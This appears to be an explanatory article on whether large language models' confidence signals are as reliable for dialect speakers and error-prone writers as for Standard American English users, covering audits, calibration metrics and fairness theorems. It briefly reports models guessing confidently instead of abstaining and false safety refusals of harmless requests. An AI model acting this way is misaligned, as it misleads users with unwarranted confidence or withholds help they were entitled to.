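# Is AI Confidence as Reliable for Dialect Speakers and People Who Write With Difficulty?

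## Dialects, unconventional writing and the confidence signals a user sees

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Readers therefore look for other clues about how far to trust an answer, such as a stated percentage, the word "probably" or the phrase "I don't know". Researchers have tested these clues, called confidence signals, mostly on questions in edited, standard English, but many people write differently because they speak a dialect, learned English as a second language or find spelling hard.

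A shopper who wants to know how to clean a jacket might type "is this jacket machine washable?" in Standard American English (SAE), the English of US schools, offices and most edited text. In African American English (AAE), a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, the question could be "this here jacket machine washable?" Someone who writes SAE but struggles with the keyboard might type "is this jakcet machne washable". In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put the SAE and AAE wordings to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, on the page for one jacket. Rufus gave the fabric and care instructions in reply to the SAE wording, but links to other jackets in reply to the AAE wording.

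The shopper can at least see that the question went unanswered, but other failures are invisible to the user. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, changed one point of grammar at a time in multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model correctly chose 7.1 when asked "How many kcal are there in one gram of ethanol?" but chose 8.1 when asked "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?" A person who asks only the second question has no other answer to compare with 8.1. If the model had attached a confidence of 95% to the right answer and 55% to the wrong one, the lower number would have warned that person, but 95% on both would have made things worse. The question is whether such warnings reach people who write in a dialect, in a second language or with many errors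 as dependably as they reach people who write SAE.

### What a dialect is

Dialects, like languages, have their own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. AAE, Appalachian English, Indian English and Singaporean English are dialects of English because they stem from the same language and their speakers can understand one another. SAE is a dialect by the same test. Politics and social standing strongly influence which ways of speaking are called languages, and they also determine which dialect is called "standard". Harvey and colleagues note that linguists contest the label and regard SAE as a constructed variety rather than one that arose naturally. "Standard" describes SAE's position in American institutions, not how well it expresses a thought.

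The label still has consequences. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which students whose writing followed AAE grammar lost more marks for errors on standardized tests. They also cite a criminal case in which a suspect asked for a "lawyer, dawg", and an opinion at the Louisiana Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog".

Some researchers call AAE African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language, and some call SAE "White Mainstream English". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, describe AAE as rule-governed, which means that it has a consistent grammar and that its speakers can make mistakes in it. In their example, "He be working", the "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he works regularly, though he may not be working now. "He working" means that he is working now.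 SAE usually uses "he works" for the habit and "he is working" for the present moment. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may accept "He be working" as valid but still explain it as a relaxed version of standard English, which misses the habitual meaning of "be".

Linguists call this form habitual "be". They call the missing verb in "He working" a zero copula, since a copula is a verb such as "is" or "are" that links a subject to what follows. The AAE question about the jacket also has a zero copula. A speaker of AAE or Appalachian English may say "it is a difference" where SAE has "there is a difference". This feature, existential "it", led to GPT-4o mini's error about ethanol. Several dialects share such features. Pan and colleagues list the zero copula before a noun as a regular feature of both AAE and Singaporean English, and "y'all" as a regular feature of AAE, Appalachian English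 and Southern English.

Pronunciation can also show up in spelling. Harvey and colleagues cite tweets with "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". But a short question may contain no sign of its writer's dialect. When Pan and colleagues applied a set of Chicano English rules to 9,348 yes/no questions, the rules changed only 3,656 of them, while the AAE rules changed 9,077. If a question has no Chicano English features, its wording gives a model no basis for treating a Chicano English speaker differently.

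### Four inputs that studies often mix

Writing can depart from SAE in several ways, and a person can also tell the model about themselves in perfect SAE. The jacket question and some invented variants of it show how different these cases are.

| Input | Example | What differs from the SAE question |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect (here AAE) | this here jacket machine washable? | The grammar and vocabulary follow a different set of shared rules |
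| Second-language English | is possible to wash this jacket in machine? | The grammar shows traces of the writer's first language and varies with the writer's skill |
| Spelling and typing errors | is this jakit mashine washible | The letters; the grammar is SAE |
| Stated background | I left school early. Is this jacket machine washable? | Nothing in the question; the model has a fact about the writer |

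Bad answers therefore have different causes. The model may have seen too little text with a dialect's grammar, or may misread a sentence by applying SAE rules. Misspellings break familiar words into unfamiliar fragments. When a user states their background, the question remains fully legible, so any change in the answer must come from how the model responds to that kind of person. A fix for one cause, such as a spelling corrector in front of the chatbot, may not help with another, and a corrector that replaced habitual "be" would change the meaning of the sentence.

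Research papers do not always separate dialect speakers from people who learned English as a second language. In their introduction, Pan and colleagues count non-native speakers among the users of non-standard varieties of American English, along with speakers of AAE and Chicano English, but their experiments test only dialects. Indian English is a borderline case because it has stable features that linguists have catalogued, yet many of its speakers learned English as a second language. A result on Indian English is evidence about a dialect, but it is rather weak evidence about someone who has just started learning English in, for example, Brazil.

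The data used to measure bias can also mix dialect with other features of writing. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of paired tweets that earlier audits had used to measure bias against AAE. Each pair contains a tweet that a classifier rated as almost certainly AAE and a "translation" into SAE by a paid crowdworker. The instructions told workers to fix punctuation, expand or replace acronyms and delete emoticons, but to keep nearly all swear words. Many workers removed swear words anyway. When the researchers searched for common ones, they found more in the AAE original than in the SAE version in over 10% of pairs. A model that reacts worse to the AAE tweet in such a pair may be reacting to profanity or informality. The earlier findings of bias may still be correct, but this collection can't show how much of the effect is due to dialect.

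For their own audit, Harvey and colleagues varied the prompts in stages. They wrote each question in SAE and five other dialects, then made every version lower-case, then removed the punctuation, then added typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Comparing the stages shows the effect of dialect alone and what the errors add. The typing errors were doubled or missing letters, swapped adjacent letters, and hits on a neighbouring key. People with low literacy also make other mistakes, especially spelling by sound, as in "mashine". Experiments with random typos therefore apply only by analogy to these writers, and to spellings such as "iont", which a spelling checker would flag although it records a pronunciation.

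Real users combine several of these features in their writing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that dialect speakers may also make distinctive typing errors, and expect those errors together with dialect grammar to do more damage than the grammar changes they tested.

### The signals and who sees them

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are the least processed confidence signal. They are easy to read in a multiple-choice test, where a probability of 0.9 on the letter B amounts to 90% confidence in option B. They are harder to read in free text, because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same fact, such as "Yes, you can machine-wash it" and "It's washable". Programmers can obtain token probabilities from some models, but the ordinary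 chat window does not show them.

Users can ask a model how sure it is of an answer. If it replies "80%", that figure is called verbalized confidence, and the model generates it word by word, just as it generates the answer. The figure may not match the model's token probabilities or how often such answers are correct.

AI models hedge without being asked, using phrases such as "probably", "I think" and "check the label to be sure". These phrases are vague, and two readers can take "probably" to mean quite different odds. The topic also prompts some hedges, however reliable the answer is. If a model ends every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, the user can't use that advice to tell which answers are less reliable.

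Agreement between repeated answers can signal confidence without the model stating how sure it is. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, and generated ten outputs for each to see how much they varied. A model that picks B ten times out of ten seems surer than one that picks it six times. But a model can also be consistently wrong. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus gave the same response whenever they repeated a prompt, which suggests that a score based on agreement would have been as high for the useless links to other jackets as for the correct care instructions.

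A model may decline to answer because it does not know the answer, which is called abstention, or because the request looks harmful, which is a safety refusal. Only abstention is a signal of the model's confidence. A safety refusal is a false refusal if the request was harmless and the model could have answered it. The user may see "I can't help with that" in either case. The value of a refusal also depends on the product. Harvey and colleagues observe that refusing to answer directly is poor service from a shop's chatbot but may be good service from a tutoring chatbot instructed not to give the solution away.

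A person using a chat window normally sees hedges, abstentions and refusals. They see a percentage only if they ask for one, and can check whether answers agree only by sending the question again in a new conversation. Hidden signals can still affect them, because a company may use token probabilities to decide when its chatbot should add a warning, search the web or hand over to a human. But proof that token probabilities work well on AAE would not show that AAE speakers ever get a usable warning.

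### Calibration and separation

One way to judge a confidence signal is by its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Separation is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model gives two right answers with 90% and 80% confidence and two wrong answers with 60% and 50%, separation is perfect, and a user who checks only the answers below 70% will catch both mistakes.

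Good calibration doesn't guarantee good separation, or the reverse. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no separation, so its user knows that three answers in ten are wrong but not which ones. A model that assigns 99% to its right answers and 96% to its wrong ones has perfect separation, but almost anyone would take the 96% at face value. Calibration matters most when a user is deciding how far to rely on a single answer, while separation matters most when deciding which answers to check. Both are averages over many questions, and an average over all users can look good even when one group gets poor signals.

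### How often leading models guess

AI models also make mistakes for people who don't write in dialect. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate". A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. In effect, it measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain.

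The rate varies widely among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 55% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

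The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and 11% of the remaining 42% is between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm gives a net score of 48, which adds correct answers, subtracts wrong ones and counts abstentions as zero. Together with a rate of 50%, this implies about 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred. Opus therefore got more questions right than Carbon, but the answers it gave were less safe to believe. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly one in five was wrong, against about one in fourteen for Carbon.

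These figures rise and fall quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. Carbon also guessed more than Argon, while its accuracy was 10 points higher.

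Artificial Analysis reports its results by subject but not by the variety of English used in the question, which is the breakdown that matters to a dialect speaker. A change of grammar can make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer, as happened with the ethanol question. If the model abstains, the user loses some time and has to ask again, whereas a guess leaves the user with a wrong answer such as 8.1.

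## What equally reliable confidence would mean, and how it can fail for one group

Researchers commonly use four measures to compare confidence signals on SAE and dialect questions, calculating each one separately for the two groups. A signal can score well on any of them and still give dialect speakers little help.

### Four measures of a confidence signal

Suppose a model has answered N questions. Answer i has a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

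To find the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. If bin k holds nₖ answers with an average confidence of pₖ, and a share aₖ of them are right, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − pₖ|

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size give the same ECE. Errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split calibration error exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence. The split shows the direction of the error, but opposite errors within a bin still cancel out.

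The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true probability that each answer is right, whereas it can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy on every question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into the squared calibration error and the variation in correctness that remains among answers with the same confidence. A model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another model and still be less well calibrated.

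AUROC measures separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

AUROC is 1 when a model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a badly calibrated model can still score 1. It also doesn't measure how often the model is right. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a fault when rating a whole system. That same property is useful, though, for comparing separation between two groups with different accuracy.

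AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, applies to a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough. Rank the answers from most to least confident, and let eₘ be the number of wrong answers among the first m. Then

AURC = (1 / N) × Σₘ (eₘ / m)

A lower AURC is better. Traub and colleagues object that AURC puts too much weight on confident mistakes. If one of four answers is wrong, AURC is 0.06 when that answer ranks last, 0.15 when it ranks third, 0.27 when it ranks second and 0.52 when it ranks first. Moving the mistake from second to first therefore adds three times as much as moving it from last to third. They propose dividing by N instead of m, which makes the increase the same at every step. AURC also rises when accuracy falls, even if the ranking is perfect. A perfect ranking gives about 0.017 when 82% of answers are right and 0.084 when 62% are, so a higher AURC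 on dialect questions is not, by itself, evidence of worse separation.

### A gap that the average hides

Suppose a model answers 900 questions in SAE and 100 in a dialect, all with 80% confidence. It gets 738 of the SAE questions (82%) and 62 of the dialect questions (62%) right. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, so accuracy matches confidence and the pooled calibration error is zero. But for dialect users, the model's confidence is 18 points higher than its accuracy. The pooled figure hides this gap because the 18 fewer right dialect answers than expected at 80% confidence are offset by 18 more right SAE answers than expected.

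A developer who noticed this could lower the confidence on every dialect answer to 62%. That would repair calibration for dialect users, but they would see 62% on right and wrong answers alike. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in lending. If a bank assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, its predictions are calibrated for that community but hurt the members who would have repaid. A chatbot that puts a warning on every answer with confidence below 70% would flag all 100 dialect answers, including the 62 right ones, but none of the 162 wrong answers in SAE.

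A more useful signal would identify the questions the model tends to misread. Suppose 50 of the 100 dialect questions contain existential "it", the feature behind GPT-4o mini's error about ethanol. If the model gets 22 of those right and 40 of the other 50, its confidence could be 44% on questions with the feature and 80% on the rest.

| | Every answer at 80% | Dialect answers at 62% | Dialect answers at 44% or 80% |
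|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all users | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| ECE, dialect users | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, dialect users | 0.268 | 0.236 | 0.203 |
| AUROC, all users | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| AUROC, dialect users | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The flat 62% and the more discerning signal have the same ECE and AUROC across all users, but only the latter helps a dialect speaker tell right answers from wrong ones. The pooled figures can also change in misleading ways. Lowering dialect confidence to 62% worsens overall ECE because the calibration errors for dialect speakers no longer cancel those for SAE speakers. It also improves overall AUROC because the group with more mistakes now has lower confidence, even though confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better within either group.

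An early experiment on language models found a gap of this kind. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. When they split the people by nationality, the match was still satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. The groups were based on the nationality of the people asked about, not the people asking, so the result bears on dialect speakers only by analogy.

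### When accuracy falls

Suppose that rewriting questions in a dialect lowers a model's accuracy from 82% to 62%. Its confidence may respond in one of three ways.

A model's confidence may stay at 82% when its accuracy falls from 82% to 62% for one group, which leaves it overconfident by 20 points. Someone who accepts any answer with confidence above 75% will then accept 38 wrong answers in every hundred instead of 18, with no sign that anything has changed.

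If confidence falls to 62% along with accuracy, it is still reliable on average. The dialect speaker gets a worse service, since more answers are wrong and more need checking, but can see this from the lower confidence.

Confidence may also fall too far, say to 42% when 62% of answers are right. Someone who discards answers below 50% then throws away 62 right answers in every hundred, so the model's apparent caution deprives dialect speakers of good answers. The ECE is 0.20 both here and where confidence stayed at 82%, so users can't tell from ECE alone whether to trust the model less or more.

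If a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, it will serve a group worse when its confidence is less reliable for that group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the image and text classifiers of the time. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the sentence pairs were grouped by the correct label and by whether they contained negation words. When the model abstained on the half it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a task with photos of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its more confident predictions there were more likely to be wrong. None of the groups was defined by dialect, but the same problem can arise in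 any group where the model makes many confident mistakes.

### Calibration and equal averages

Calibration within each group generally conflicts with another requirement that seems fair, which is that right answers carry the same average confidence whoever asks the question, and that wrong answers do too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They were writing about scores for people, such as a defendant's risk of being arrested again, but the proof also applies to answers if "person" becomes "answer" and "arrested again" becomes "right". Calibration and both equal averages can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, which here means the same accuracy. All three can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions is close to true.

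Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Let a be the model's accuracy for a group, R its average confidence on right answers and W its average confidence on wrong ones. In a calibrated group the average confidence equals the accuracy, so

aR + (1 − a)W = a, and therefore 1 − R = ((1 − a) / a) × W

The multiplier (1 − a) / a is 0.22 for SAE users, who get 82% accuracy, and 0.61 for dialect users, who get 62%. If wrong answers average 50% confidence in both groups, right answers must average 89% for SAE users and 69% for dialect users for confidence to match accuracy overall. Both groups can meet this requirement with the same two averages only if wrong answers get 0% confidence and right answers get 100%, which is perfect prediction.

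Pleiss and colleagues then asked whether confidence could stay calibrated if only one average, such as confidence on wrong answers, had to be equal across groups. In many cases it can. Suppose wrong answers average 40% confidence for SAE users and 55% for dialect users, and nobody knows how to make confidence more informative for dialect users. The developer can equalize the averages by replacing the confidence on a random 36% or so of SAE answers with a flat 82%. This makes confidence less informative for SAE users without improving it for dialect users. The researchers prove that no calibrated alternative does better, and suggest that in practice it may be wiser to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

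Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that the theorems, which are often misread, apply to the scores themselves. A yes-or-no decision based on calibrated scores can still have equal error rates in both groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the condition. If a chatbot adds a warning when its confidence is below 70%, then in each group at least 70% of the answers without a warning must be right, and fewer than 70% of the answers with one. At the accuracies above, a warning that flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones for both SAE and dialect users meets this condition. But 91% of the answers without a warning would be right for SAE users, and only 79% for dialect users.

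Petersen and colleagues propose instead that a fair score should have similar calibration error and similar separation in every group. These two aims don't conflict with each other, whereas calibration and equal averages do. Equal accuracy across groups would remove that conflict. The developer of a courtroom risk score can't change how often defendants are arrested again, but the developer of a language model can raise its accuracy on dialect questions. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, abstaining improved accuracy in every group.

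### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues responded to the conflict by strengthening calibration instead of requiring equal averages. Their condition, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection, at every confidence level. The groups can overlap and might include AAE questions, health questions and questions with existential "it". The flat 62% is calibrated for dialect questions as a whole but is too high for the questions with existential "it", where only 44% of answers are right.

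A standard algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, allowing for how many answers it affects. It changes the confidence of those answers to the share that were right, then repeats until no large gap is left. On the data the algorithm uses, each correction also lowers the Brier score, so the extra protection does not make confidence less accurate.

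Detommaso and colleagues applied this method to language models. They had to create the groups themselves, by clustering similar prompts and by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. A question about grammar could define a dialect group in the same way.

The choice of groups matters because confidence can match accuracy across a whole group but not within parts of it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) starts with confidence scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that were already multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers scored at 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, only 50.0% of its answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, at almost the same confidence.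 Adding groups based on features of the reasoning like this one lowered the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets. A single "dialect" group could hide similar differences between questions the model reads correctly and questions it misreads.

Multicalibration needs labelled examples for every combination of group and confidence level, so each combination may have very few. If 50 dialect questions contain existential "it" and the developer uses ten confidence levels, each correction relies on an average of five answers. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the method overfits in such conditions, meaning that it adjusts confidence to fit chance patterns in the sample. The method also can't protect dialect speakers whose questions contain no dialect features.

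### Why small dialect sets look badly calibrated

Few dialect test sets are large, and ECE tends to be too high on small ones. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and one bin contains ten answers at 80% confidence. On average eight will be right, but exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. When six or ten are right, the bin shows a 20-point gap, and because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The average gap from chance alone is about 10 points with ten answers in the bin and about 1 point with a thousand. A model can therefore seem worse calibrated on 100 dialect questions than on 10,000 SAE questions when there is no real difference. Petersen and colleagues warn against this comparison.

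Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the problem by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The overestimate was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was greater than 10%, and detecting 2% took more than 10,000 answers. The invented 18-point gap would probably still be detectable, because with 62 right answers out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 52% to 72%, which excludes 80%. A five-point gap could not be reliably detected in a sample of that size.

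Rewriting questions in dialect helps when comparing expected calibration error (ECE), because the Standard American English (SAE) and dialect versions contain the same number of questions. But the bias doesn't cancel exactly, because ECE overestimates calibration error more for the better-calibrated version. The difference between the two can therefore look smaller than it is.

Putting equal numbers of answers in each bin reduces the bias, as does estimating it with a formula and subtracting it. Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for each group, so that readers can see how uncertain the results from small samples are. In their analysis of reoffending among young people in Catalonia, which used 4,652 records, the intervals for small groups were so wide that almost no reliable conclusions about fairness were possible.

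Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting. Their method instead gives an estimate that, on average, does not exceed the true error. This makes it useful for showing that dialect users face at least a certain amount of miscalibration, but a low estimate from a small dataset is poor evidence that they face none.

### Confidence when the wording changes

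All four measures compare confidence with correctness, but none of them tests what happens to confidence when someone rewords a question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures of how confidence responds to changes in language:

- *Robustness* is high if confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning. They used ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and subtracted the average standard deviation of the confidence scores from 1.
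- *Stability* applies the same calculation to ten answers sampled from a single prompt, using the largest set of answers that share a meaning.
- *Sensitivity* is high if confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

None of these requires knowing which answers are right.

A simulation shows why the researchers wanted these measures. It has 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each question. At a difficulty of 0.3, each answer has a 70% chance of being right. One imaginary estimator bases its confidence only on the question's difficulty, so it gives 70% to all ten answers to that question. Its results are excellent by the usual standards, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its stability is a perfect 1, but its sensitivity is 0. It ranks easy questions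 above hard ones, which is enough for a high AUROC, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence, as it would with 7.1 and 8.1 in the ethanol example.

Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, with four sets of factual questions. Most methods scored high on robustness and stability and low on sensitivity. These are the averages across models for six of the methods on one of the question sets, PopQA:

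| Method | Where the confidence comes from | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model states a figure | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Attention score | Internal attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
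| P(IK) | A classifier reading the model's internal state at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | A classifier reading the model's internal state at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

P(IK) is a real method that works like the imaginary estimator, since it computes confidence before the model has written an answer. It ranked best overall among the ten methods across all the measures, despite a sensitivity of zero. Methods that use the answer tended to be more sensitive, but no method was best on every measure. Larger models scored only slightly better on the three new measures.

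These results concern dialect only indirectly. Xia and colleagues worked in English and reworded the instructions but not the question. Changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question" is a much smaller change than turning an SAE question into AAE, and less likely to affect how the model interprets the question. They also left out confidence based on agreement between repeated answers, because their measures depend on comparing such answers.

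### Should confidence move with the wording?

If a shopper asks in AAE about a jacket and gets the same correct care instructions as an SAE speaker, the AI's confidence should not be lower, because a drop would penalize the shopper's grammar. On the ethanol question, however, confidence should have fallen along with accuracy. Steady confidence is good only when the chance of being right is also steady and the confidence was accurate to begin with. On PopQA, for example, verbalized confidence scored 0.98 for robustness but differed from true accuracy by 61 points on average.

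Researchers can test whether a model's confidence is equally reliable for two groups by using pairs of questions that differ only in wording. In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, "his" or "her". It would work equally well for questions rewritten in a dialect. Each answer gets a certainty between 0 and 1, made negative if the answer is wrong, and the pair's score is 1 minus half the difference between the two values. If a model is right in Standard American English and wrong in the dialect, with a certainty of 0.9 both times, the pair scores 0.1. If its certainty in the wrong answer is only 0.2, the pair scores 0.45. But two equally confident wrong answers score 1, the highest possible score, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

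Pairs can't settle every case, because a model answering a real user gets only one wording. If nothing distinguishes the dialect questions it misreads from those it reads correctly, it can be calibrated only by lowering its confidence on all of them, including the ones it gets right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this kind of unevenness with an invented example in which a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it rains that often in each. The mayor of the rainy city complains that its sunny days got gloomier forecasts than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The same defence covers lower confidence in a right answer to a dialect question, as long as the misread questions can't be told apart from the others. If a feature such as existential "it" does distinguish them, lowering confidence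 equally on every dialect question makes it too low for the questions the model reads correctly and leaves it too high for the ones it misreads.

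## How much accuracy falls when questions are written in dialect

The jacket and ethanol questions show that dialect wording can keep a user from getting the right answer, but not how often this happens. The rate matters because a model's confidence is reliable only if it falls as much as its accuracy does.

Accuracy is easier to measure than calibration. With 400 pairs of questions, a researcher can detect a drop in accuracy of about three percentage points, but not a calibration error of that size. Most dialect studies report only accuracy, so their results show how far a model's confidence should fall but not whether it did.

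### How researchers turn a question into dialect

The most direct way to get questions in dialect is to have people who speak it write them. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 questions for a benchmark called ReDial. The speakers could change phrasing and add fillers but had to leave numbers, names and units alone. A second AAE speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. In one question, "John is raising money for a school trip" became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip".

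These AAE rewrites are often chattier than the originals as well as being in another dialect. One logic puzzle, for example, opens with "Aight, check this". Human writers can also alter the meaning. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions of Vietnam rewrite 400 questions and other test items in their own dialects. Two reviewers checked each of the 2,400 rewrites. In 72% of their ratings the meaning was fully preserved, in 21% partly preserved and in 6.5% not preserved.

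Multi-VALUE, the tool behind many dialect tests, instead uses rules based on eWAVE, an atlas of 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. It finds where a feature could occur in an SAE sentence and makes the change, so "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in AAE. It inserts common features more often than rare ones, but gives the rare ones extra weight to stress-test models. Researchers can also apply one rule at a time, which is how Pan and colleagues isolated existential "it".

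The text these rules produce may not resemble anyone's writing. The atlas covers grammar, mostly from speech, and leaves out vocabulary and spelling. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native linguists and other native speakers to rate how common each feature is in their own dialect, and their ratings agreed with the atlas for only 34% of features. Some rules are also too loose. For example, the rule for plural "you" permits "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", though only one or two of these may be right for a given dialect.

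*Trans-EnV* (2025) used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks in 38 varieties of English, and seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten versions. Oh and colleagues found faults in this method that could bias a test in either direction. In one set of model-written guidelines, the example for a rule about verb tense changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". Models that followed the example deleted dates, so that "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained". If the answer depends on the day, the rewritten question can't be answered, but a wrong answer still counts as a dialect failure. Language models also tend to slip back into SAE grammar when told to avoid it, which instead makes a dialect test too easy. Oh and colleagues had a language model write their own conversations from rules that native linguists had checked. Native speakers of six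 dialects preferred these conversations to those from *Trans-EnV* about 99% of the time.

### ReDial: questions rewritten by AAE speakers

Lin and colleagues took their questions from seven existing benchmarks. Some require a short Python program, some are arithmetic word problems and some are logic puzzles. The rest are planning problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. Each lists the steps of a job, how long they take and which must come before others, and the solver must find the shortest total time. In one about a fishing trip, the solver has to notice that buying the pole and buying the bait can happen at the same time.

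The researchers tested 13 models in late 2024. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the questions in SAE and 52.9% in AAE, a loss of 6.8 percentage points, or 11% of the SAE score. Only Llama-3-8B, a small open model, showed no statistically significant drop.

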